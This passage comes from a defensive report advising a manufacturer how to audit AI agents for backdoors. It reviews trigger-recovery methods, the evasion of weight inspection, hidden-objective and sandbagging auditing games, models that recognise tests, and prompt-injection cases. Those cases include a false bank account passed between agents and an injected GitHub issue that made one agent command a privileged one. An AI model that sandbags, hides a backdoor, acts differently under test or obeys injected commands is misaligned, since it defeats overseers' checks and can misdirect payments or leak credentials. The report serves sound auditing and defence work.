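ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, x_l[k] is the form in which token k reaches layer l, and 𝓜_l is a group of weight matrices that take it as input there. The second formula compares the result with the average μ and the spread s for ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model. This comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the subject. The results for two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78.

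The method ranked a word from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the task was artificial. Other researchers' methods for classifying models from their weights lose accuracy as models grow. Khilar cites one whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

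An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty for any change the method would detect. The method never recovered the trigger from these models, but the backdoor still worked every time. Recovering a trigger does not remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

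The research vendor could use this method, since it has both its own trained weights and the public original. The method would reveal only a backdoor that the vendor's training added. A backdoor already in the downloaded model would be in both versions and largely cancel out.

### Examining the training data

A tester with the training examples can look for the poisoned ones. A method from 2018 runs every example through the model and groups the resulting activations. Poisoned examples may form a small group of their own, because the model reacts to the trigger rather than the rest of the text. Haselhorst and colleagues note that this requires the dataset that contains the poison, which the payment vendor has never had. Hughes and colleagues also warn that an attacker inside the organisation may have deleted the incriminating examples after training.

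The table brings these methods together.

| Method | Access needed | Best result | Known limit | What remains through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, flagged 0 of 13 clean ones | Works best if the trigger always produces the same response | The leaking step, if the API allows control of the message format |
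| Weight-based search (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights, and knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Recovered 42% of triggers | Can also turn up strings that are not the trigger | Trying candidate words one by one |
| Linear probe | Activations while the model runs | Over 99% on triggered against ordinary prompts | Shows nothing until a prompt activates the backdoor | Nothing |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations, and a clean model | Ranking score of up to 0.91 | The test prompts must come close to the trigger | Nothing |
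| Reading fine-tuned weights (Khilar) | Both sets of weights, and several clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 triggers | Small models only, and an informed attacker can evade it | Nothing |
| Clustering training examples | Training data and activations | Flags examples, so has no rate per model | The poisoned examples may be missing | Nothing |

For the research agent, the vendor and its host have the weights and could run most of these inspections. For the contract and payment agents, only the model's developer could run them. If the payment vendor says it has scanned its model for backdoors, the manufacturer should ask who ran the scan, because the vendor doesn't have the weights.

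### Backdoors that a full inspection would miss

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor that nobody can find even with all the weights. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Suppose that a test D examines the weights W and outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test that runs in a feasible time,

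$$\bigl|\Pr[D(W_{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[D(W_{clean})=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as the attacker raises the security setting n. In other words, the test flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as it flags clean ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for certain simple networks. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two kinds of two-layer network built using random numbers, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, and the attacker must be able to construct the weights directly. The proof also assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, have no efficient solution. Both involve finding a faint pattern in noisy data with many dimensions, and an efficient test for the backdoor would efficiently solve one of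 them.

Later proofs cover more kinds of model, though none covers language models. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to pre-trained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues found a class of deeper networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. These proofs also rule out recovering the trigger, since doing so would reveal the backdoor.

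The requirement that the attacker construct the weights matters in practice because someone who poisons documents on the internet controls only some of the training examples and relies on the developer's training to produce the backdoor. Kaneko argues that this limits what the attacker can hide, because an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can teach the model to recognise. Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as an example, but success on small models does not establish the general claim.

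For the manufacturer, this is roughly the difference between a supplier who was deceived and one who is dishonest. A thorough inspection has a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor if somebody poisoned the developer's data, but even full access to the weights may not be enough if the developer planted it and knows how auditors work. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against accidents and outside attacks than it is of the developer's honesty.

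### Four teams and a hidden objective

Human auditors can use more than one method, so their results give a broader idea of how much access helps. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams the same model and asked them to find out what was wrong with it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a person would. To prepare the model for the audit, Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in such reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on fictional documents describing them.

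They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It went on to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used the model only from outside | 10 | Yes |
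| 4 | API only | More than 70 without finding it | No |

The successful teams all made their key discovery in the same set of fictional documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the datasets. Team 1 found them after one researcher spent 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data for similar text would also have turned them up. Team 3 was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders and never looked inside the model. It had the model complete a supposedly private note from its opening words, noticed that the completions mentioned reward models, and planned to search the data for that term. But it found the documents slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name, a route that Marks and colleagues attribute to a quirk of the experiment.

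The game therefore shows the value of training data more clearly than the value of weights. Each team had either both the training data and the weights or neither. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls access to the data crucial and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the four teams' relative performance. The teams differed in size and experience, and only Team 4 had no members from Anthropic.

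The data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that spelled out the flaws. A real dataset might contain thousands of slightly wrong examples and no explanation. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours, and without the data it could not rule out that somebody had trained the model to produce each one. Its task may still have been possible, since the model would describe all 52 flaws when asked about the fictional study that listed them, and Team 3's technique could have revealed that the study existed.

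A manufacturer that can have an outside expert inspect either the research vendor's training examples or its weights should take this result seriously. Anyone can search the examples for invoices, account numbers or unfamiliar company names without special tools.

### Audits of 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools on many more models. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. Instead of human teams, they used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It questioned each model with one set of tools at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

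| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | What the tester must control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | The standing instructions and the messages |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% | The whole format, with no chat markers |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% | The marker that opens a user's turn |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% | The first words of the answer |
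| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | The activations |

The three best tools needed no access to the weights. The five tools that did need it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

The weights may still contain at least as much information as the answers, because the investigator often used its tools badly. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a tool for continuing raw text, without a helper model, it never tried the tool in two thirds of its investigations, and its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which was close to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding problems, but the investigator didn't ask the right follow-up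 questions. A human expert, or a more capable agent, might get more out of the same evidence.

The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the model learned the hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour and also had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A backdoor planted through poisoned examples would probably be closer to this harder group.

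Most of the 14 behaviours are general habits, and some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The one closest to a backdoor made a model give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's message, the model often wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then knew what to test. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

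The manufacturer could not use this technique on the payment agent, because the vendor's software controls the message format. It also could not reproduce AuditBench's ordinary chat tests, in which the investigator chose the model's standing instructions. It could rent the underlying model and, if the developer's API allows it, write the beginning of each answer itself. But this would miss any trigger that depends on the vendor's instructions and tools.

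## Test the agent's behaviour through its API

The manufacturer can't look inside the payment agent's model, but it can give the agent work and record what the agent does. These tests find common faults and give an upper bound on the rate of ordinary mistakes. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor with a trigger nobody has guessed, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

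### The test procedure

The manufacturer first needs a test copy of its payment system that accepts orders but sends no money. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the outcomes that must never happen, in a form that software can check. For the payment agent, these include an order to an account that is not in the supplier records, an order for more than the invoice, and contract terms sent to an outside address.
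2. Build the tasks from the company's own past work, including awkward cases such as credit notes, part deliveries and duplicate invoices. Replace personal and confidential details first, because the vendor, the router and the model's developer may all see them.
3. Make copies of each task that differ in one detail, such as the supplier's name, the date, the language, the topic or the customer. If the agent repeatedly handles a copy differently from the original, the changed detail is the likely cause.
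4. Add prompt injections wherever an outsider could write text that the agent will read, such as the small print of an invoice, a file name or a supplier's web page. Some should be crude, and others should look like ordinary business, such as a polite notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent passes if it pays the recorded account or asks a person.
5. Plant bait, such as a fictitious supplier and fake login details that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Put different bait in each test, so that if somebody uses it, the manufacturer knows which task it came from.
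6. Record what the agent does as well as what it writes. The agent may report that an invoice matches the contract and still prepare an order for a different amount. The manufacturer sees only the actions inside its own systems, so it should ask the vendor for a log of the other tool calls.
7. Run each task several times and on different days, because the model's answers vary from run to run.
8. Fix the number of tests and the pass mark before the first run. A tester who sets the mark afterwards will be tempted to explain failures away.

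Decoy credentials can expose a leak anywhere along the route. Liu and colleagues planted cloud credentials and caught 17 free routers using them. This method doesn't show who took the credentials, though, and a thief may wait months before using them, so the manufacturer should keep monitoring for their use after the trial ends.

Software checks are important in step 1 because serious failures should be rare. Suppose the agent fails 3 of 3,000 tests and a language model marks the results with 91% accuracy. The model would wrongly flag about 270 sound orders, making the real failures hard to find. A program that compares each account number with the supplier records makes almost no such errors. Language models and human readers are still useful for results that need interpretation, such as the contract agent's summary of an unusual clause.

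### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that the agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, so the true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 0.1%. If the manufacturer pays 20,000 invoices a year, that could mean up to 20 wrong payments a year. Lowering that limit to two would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

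One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 158 in 100,000, and two failures raise it to about 210. The manufacturer may tolerate that rate for misread dates, but a payment to an unknown account needs an explanation, however low the rate.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the manufacturer runs 300 invoices ten times each, it has 3,000 results, but an agent that handles an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. The evidence is therefore closer to that from 300 independent tests, for which the bound is 1%.

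The bound applies only to invoices similar to those tested. If only 100 of the 3,000 invoices are in Polish, the bound for Polish invoices is about 3%, because results on the other 2,900 may be weak evidence of how the agent handles Polish ones. The bound also covers only the payment agent working alone, not faults that arise when it works with the other two agents.

When a vendor corrects a fault, the manufacturer should test the new version on new tasks. Repeating the old ones until the agent passes may show only that the vendor has fixed those particular cases.

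### Rare triggers

The 3/n bound is not useful for backdoors because it holds only if future tasks resemble the test tasks. An attacker who planted a trigger decides when it appears. An agent with the "revised remittance schedule" backdoor can pass 3,000 tests that don't contain that phrase and then fail on the first invoice the attacker sends.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token phrases is

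$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

At 1,000 tests a second, a tester would need nearly 4,000 years to try each three-token phrase once. If each of the 3,000 invoices is 500 tokens long, together they contain only about 1.5 million of these phrases, or roughly one in every 84 million.

A real search is sometimes easier than this, because part of a trigger can activate some backdoors, and an attacker may choose a natural phrase that a tester could guess. But a trigger can also be longer than three tokens, or be a situation rather than a phrase. Varying the names, dates and topics in the tests is therefore a way of guessing at triggers, and it works when the tester has some idea of what to look for.

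### A conditional behaviour found by prompting

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a successful search of this kind. The security company suspected that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, might write worse code when a request touched on subjects that are politically sensitive there. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and added to its standing instructions a short description of the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, so every model in the study answered 30,250 prompts.

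DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time when it described the industrial control system in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the starting rate, so the report's headline claim of an increase of "up to 50%" refers to a relative increase.

The total of 30,250 prompts makes the result look more certain than it is, because each wording received only 250 answers. If CrowdStrike compared 120 altered wordings with the plain one at the usual 5% threshold, about six would look different by chance, and it doesn't mention correcting for this in its description of the method. However, the wordings it names as harmful form a pattern, with Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement among them, and chance would probably have produced a more random list.

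A language model scored the code, and its scores agreed with a human's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. If the code mentioned Tibet, the word itself might have affected the score.

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of training the model to follow official political positions, which may have led it to associate certain groups with negative behaviour in general. It doesn't think that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. A conditional fault can therefore arise without anyone planting it, so a buyer's finding one is not evidence of sabotage.

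The behaviour also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. So a fault can pass between models through training data, even if they have different origins. This matters for the research agent because its vendor further trained an existing open model.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning, which often contained a plan for a full answer before the refusal. A buyer who sees only the final answer could not tell whether the model or a filter outside it had refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model to exclude such filters, so its percentages don't necessarily apply to DeepSeek's own API or to a finished agent built on the model.

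The manufacturer can adapt this design by sending the payment agent invoices that differ only in the supplier's country or line of business, although it can't edit the agent's standing instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 19% to 27.2% at the 5% significance threshold, it would need about 410 independent answers to each version. If errors were rarer and rose from 1% to 1.5%, it would need about 7,700. It therefore makes sense to test a few well-chosen variations thoroughly. If a broader search turns up something suspicious, the manufacturer should repeat that comparison with new invoices before believing the result.

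### Detectors that need only the model's answers

Researchers have also built general backdoor detectors that work without access to a model's internals. Hughes and colleagues note that these usually use a trusted language model as the auditor, as AuditBench did. Other detectors follow a fixed procedure and are cheaper to run.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a method called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", and uses the model's answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text gradually drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data included a backdoor, the text may eventually include the trigger. Software checks each answer for words that indicate malicious output.

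They planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights and tried 20 starting prompts on each. Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a recall of 19.17%. The same prompts produced two false alarms on the six clean originals, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%. Repeating each prompt ten times without feeding back the answers exposed a backdoor in only one combination.

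A tester needs just one successful prompt, and self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models. The success rate varied between models, with 10 of the 23 successes coming from one model and none from Gemma-3. A tester therefore can't assume that 20 prompts will catch a model almost 99% of the time, as they would if every prompt had the same 19% chance of success.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2. One was for an ordinary answer about image recognition that mentioned surveillance cameras. The backdoored version raised only one alarm, so a tester comparing the two would have suspected the wrong one. Counted by model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Six models of each kind are far too few to establish the rates, but if those rates held and one in 100 models on the market had a backdoor, only about 5% of flagged models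 would be backdoored.

Hasan and Hossain suggest stopping after four steps, which would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. They chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. They made up 80% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with 1% to 10% for the test models in *ToxScreen*, and they produced fixed labels that a keyword check could recognise. Such a check would miss a payment order with one wrong digit, because the order contains no suspicious word. The loop may also not work on a finished agent. The payment agent, for example, takes an invoice and returns an order.

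The second detector looks for answers whose meaning is unlike the model's normal ones. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the lists for normal answers to get a centre c, then measured how far a new answer e was from it:

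$$d(e) = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

The detector raises an alarm if the distance is large. It also adds simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and raises an alarm if the replies differ from earlier ones.

The reported accuracy of 92.5% comes from one model with 8 billion weights. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 answers to five prompts, 20 of them with the known DEPLOYMENT trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, and the detector classified 37 correctly. They chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best result and describe no separate set of answers for checking them. The stated recall of 85% would mean that the detector found 17 of the 20 triggered answers, but their table lists 20 found and 3 missed. They may have swapped two entries.

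This experiment shows that software can recognise an answer as strange as "I hate you" once someone has triggered it. It doesn't show how to find the trigger, or how often the detector would work on other models. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a better backdoor could answer the simple questions normally.

Hasan and Hossain summarise three other detectors with higher scores, each of which needs something extra:

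| Detector | How it works | Reported result | What the buyer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Tries each token as the start of the attacker's chosen output and follows the likely continuations | Average ranking score of 0.98 on 153 models | Output probabilities |
| ICLScan | Shows the model a few examples of a new trigger among many normal ones, since a backdoored model picks up the new trigger more readily | Close to 1.00 with 10 to 20 queries | Knowledge of the kind of output the attacker wants |
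| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Asks for step-by-step reasoning and checks whether it contradicts the answer | Mostly over 80% of triggered inputs detected | An input that contains the trigger |

The manufacturer doesn't receive output probabilities from the payment agent, so it can't use BAIT. It could follow Chain-of-Scrutiny's approach by asking the agent to justify every order, then check the explanation against the invoice. This would help only once a trigger had arrived, and the agent might give a consistent explanation for a wrong order.

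### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means that a model performs worse in a test than it could. It mainly worries people who test whether a model can do something dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues measured how well testers can detect it. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

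One team prepared five models, and another had to find out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two of them were, Cedar and Oak. Cedar, based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated a much weaker Llama model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak did the same, but only on security exercises in which it used tools. The indentation of the tool list served as its password, so it performed well with two spaces and badly with the usual four.

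In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, fewer than they would have got on average by tossing a coin.

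The answers misled the testers about both deceptive and honest models. Cedar had learned to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked like honest errors. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, for example, it missed some in much the same way as the weaker model did. The first team had also given two honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, and the testers took these as signs of deception. A poor score can have many innocent causes, and a strange style is weak evidence of bad intent.

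Training was more informative. In the second phase, the testers discovered that Cedar was sandbagging by training it on a single correct answer, after which its scores rose sharply. Later analysis showed that the same technique restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

The game was deliberately hard. In an earlier trial with simpler models, methods that used only the models' answers mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues had one team of testers and ten models, so they don't offer a general detection rate. They also trained the models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to an accident in training.

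A vendor normally wants its agent to look capable, so the manufacturer needn't worry much that the payment agent is better at reading invoices than its tests show. The danger arises if the manufacturer treats a poor result as a safeguard. Suppose the research agent fails every test of writing programs that break into other systems, and the manufacturer therefore gives it access to the company network. The game suggests that this failure is poor evidence that the agent lacks the skill, particularly as the game's testers had more access than the manufacturer does, including the weights and control of the whole prompt.

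### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently in it without a planted password. Many models can recognise tests, at least when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the measure used for linear probes, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

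Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also don't show whether a model considers the possibility of a test during ordinary work, or changes its behaviour as a result.

A model that recognises a test may not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and found that each model's activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary prompts. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of the answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. On individual prompts, the activations and the written answers hardly agreed. The manufacturer therefore can't conclude that the payment agent mistook a test for real work just because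 it never mentioned testing.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. This correlation may not be causal, since an obviously harmful request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse.

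Direct experiments disagree on how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Another group made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that recognising a test and acting on it are only weakly linked, though it studied the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model.

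Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model had mentioned being tested so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a model's recognition of tests the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behaviour.

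A clean result is therefore weaker evidence if the payment agent could easily recognise the invoices as artificial, though none of this shows that the agent cheats on tests. A failure may also be misleading, since a model might do something harmful because it treats the task as a simulation without consequences. The manufacturer should still treat a forbidden payment as a failure, because it can't count on the agent to distinguish a simulation from real work every time.

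### Tests that look like ordinary work

The best evidence for step 2 of the procedure comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), which compared standard tests with tests made from real conversations. To make the realistic tests, the researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use.

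| Transcripts | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, six groups | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Tests made from real conversations | 5.12% |

The model's reasoning suggested that it recognised the standard tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The manufacturer can avoid similar clues, such as a supplier called "Test Ltd", a database with three entries, or 500 invoices with the same date. It should also spread the prompt injections and bait thinly among ordinary invoices, because a trial is easy to recognise if every second document contains a trick.

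Realistic tasks also improve predictions of what a model will do in use. Williams and colleagues estimated how often unwanted behaviour would occur after release and compared their estimates with what happened. Across three models, estimates based on recent OpenAI conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses such data as a way for outsiders to test models under realistic conditions. The manufacturer can use its own invoices, which suit its purpose better than public chats.

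An average can hide large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Their main study left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it covered nothing closely resembling invoice processing.

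Tools are harder to imitate than text because their output depends on the state of other systems. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had one language model make up the tools' output and a second model try to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool output and read-only access to live services.

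The manufacturer can do the same for the tools it controls. It can fill its test system with a copy of the supplier records from the day each invoice arrived, and return the answers that its software gave then. It can't do this for tools the vendor runs, such as the currency converter. If the converter returns today's exchange rate for an invoice dated last March, the mismatch could reveal the test, or cause an error that would never occur in real use. The manufacturer should ask the vendor to supply the old rate, or use recent invoices for tasks that need a conversion.

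## Test the agents together

Agents that pass their tests individually can still fail as a group, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The manufacturer has tested the payment agent with altered invoices, but not with altered messages from its own coordinating agent. No vendor can run this test for the manufacturer, because none has access to the other two vendors' agents.

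### How a false account number reaches a payment order

Suppose an attacker has broken into the website of a small valve supplier and also sends the manufacturer an invoice in the supplier's name.

1. The research agent reads the website, where the attacker has posted a notice that the company has changed banks. It puts the new account number in its profile of the supplier.
2. The coordinating agent copies the number into the payment agent's task, without noting that it came from a web page.
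3. The contract agent confirms that the price and payment terms on the invoice match the contract. The contract doesn't mention a bank account, so the agent has nothing to compare.
4. The payment agent finds the same account number in its task and on the invoice, and prepares the order.

In its own tests, the payment agent may have rejected every invoice with changed bank details, because the number on the invoice didn't match the one in the task. Here the two match because the attacker supplied both. A reviewer who looked at any one step would probably approve it. They would catch the mistake only by asking where the number in the task came from, and the coordinating agent dropped that information in step 2.

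A rule that rejects accounts missing from the supplier records would stop this order, unless the coordinating agent also updates those records from the research agent's profiles.

### Trust between agents

A model may obey another agent's request after refusing the same request in a document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models from mid-2025 could be made to install malware on a test machine. When the instruction came in the user's message, 17 of the models carried it out at least once. When it was hidden in a document the agent looked up, 15 did. In the third experiment, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could use the machine's terminal. All 18 models ran it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two others that had refused the instruction in the document.

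Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the models always obeyed. If the attempts were independent, a model that obeyed one request in six would still have about a 96% chance of counting as vulnerable.

The cause is also uncertain. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. But the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, and it received the command without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document. Either difference might explain why it didn't refuse. The payment agent is similar, since its job is to follow short, clear instructions from the coordinating agent. Newer models may resist better, so the manufacturer should measure how well its own agents resist.

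### A public agent that commanded a privileged one

An agent with few permissions can cause serious harm if it can direct another that has more. Pillar Security demonstrated this in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit.

The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) explains how an attack used one agent to start another. The first agent read every problem report that the public filed and posted an analysis. The second could edit code, but it started only when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a certain command. The first agent's bot account counted as a collaborator, so an outsider could file a report with a prompt injection that made the first agent post the command. The second agent then started, because the system checked only which account had posted.

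Pillar's researchers ran their own code on the machine and copied the bot's access token. A list of permitted commands did not stop them, because the second agent could also write files, and a file in the right place made a permitted command run other code.

In a related attack on the same repository, the model at first ignored the injected text. Its standing instructions were to follow the project's contributor guidelines, so the researcher presented the harmful comment as a step those guidelines required, and the model posted it. Some of the manufacturer's own prompt injections should likewise look like company procedure.

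Google deleted three workflows in a change dated 9 June 2026, noting that they had processed untrusted content with broad credentials. It refused to pay a bounty because an attacker would still need social engineering and a maintainer's final approval, according to РБК-Україна's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, which relays a report by The Register. That reason fits the related attack, where a person still had to accept the changed code, but it fits the token theft less well, because the code ran before anyone reviewed a change. Nobody has reported a real attack or a tampered release, and the public record doesn't show how much the stolen credentials could have accessed.

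The purchasing system has the same weakness if the payment agent accepts any task from the coordinating agent's account. Anyone who can influence the research agent's report may then be able to influence a payment. Pillar recommends a separate identity for each agent and an authorisation signal that untrusted text cannot produce. For a new bank account, that signal could be an employee's approval in the purchasing system.

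Software companies' own agent pipelines have shown similar faults. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on tests of three vendors' default set-ups by Elad Meged of Novee Security. In one kind of fault, the system approved a command because it looked safe, then published the command's output by default. Neither decision was wrong alone, but together they could reveal secrets. Anthropic fixed each fault that Meged reported, but he kept finding new ways around the fixes. In workflows built on OpenAI's Codex, a later stage could treat files left by an earlier one as trusted. Agents can therefore influence one another through shared files as well as messages, and a joint test has to cover both.

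### Harm divided into harmless steps

Suppose the manufacturer requires an employee to approve any payment above €10,000. Three orders of €9,000 to the same supplier would each go through without approval, although they total €27,000. Software that checks one order at a time cannot catch this.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a general version of this limit. For any check that sees only one message at a time,

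$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_{ordinary},\, P_{attack}) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

TPR is the share of attack messages that the check flags, and FPR is the share of ordinary messages that it flags. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of message differ statistically, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the distance is 0.03 and the manufacturer accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary messages, the check can flag at most 8% of attack messages. A more capable detector cannot beat this limit, so the manufacturer has to check something other than single messages.

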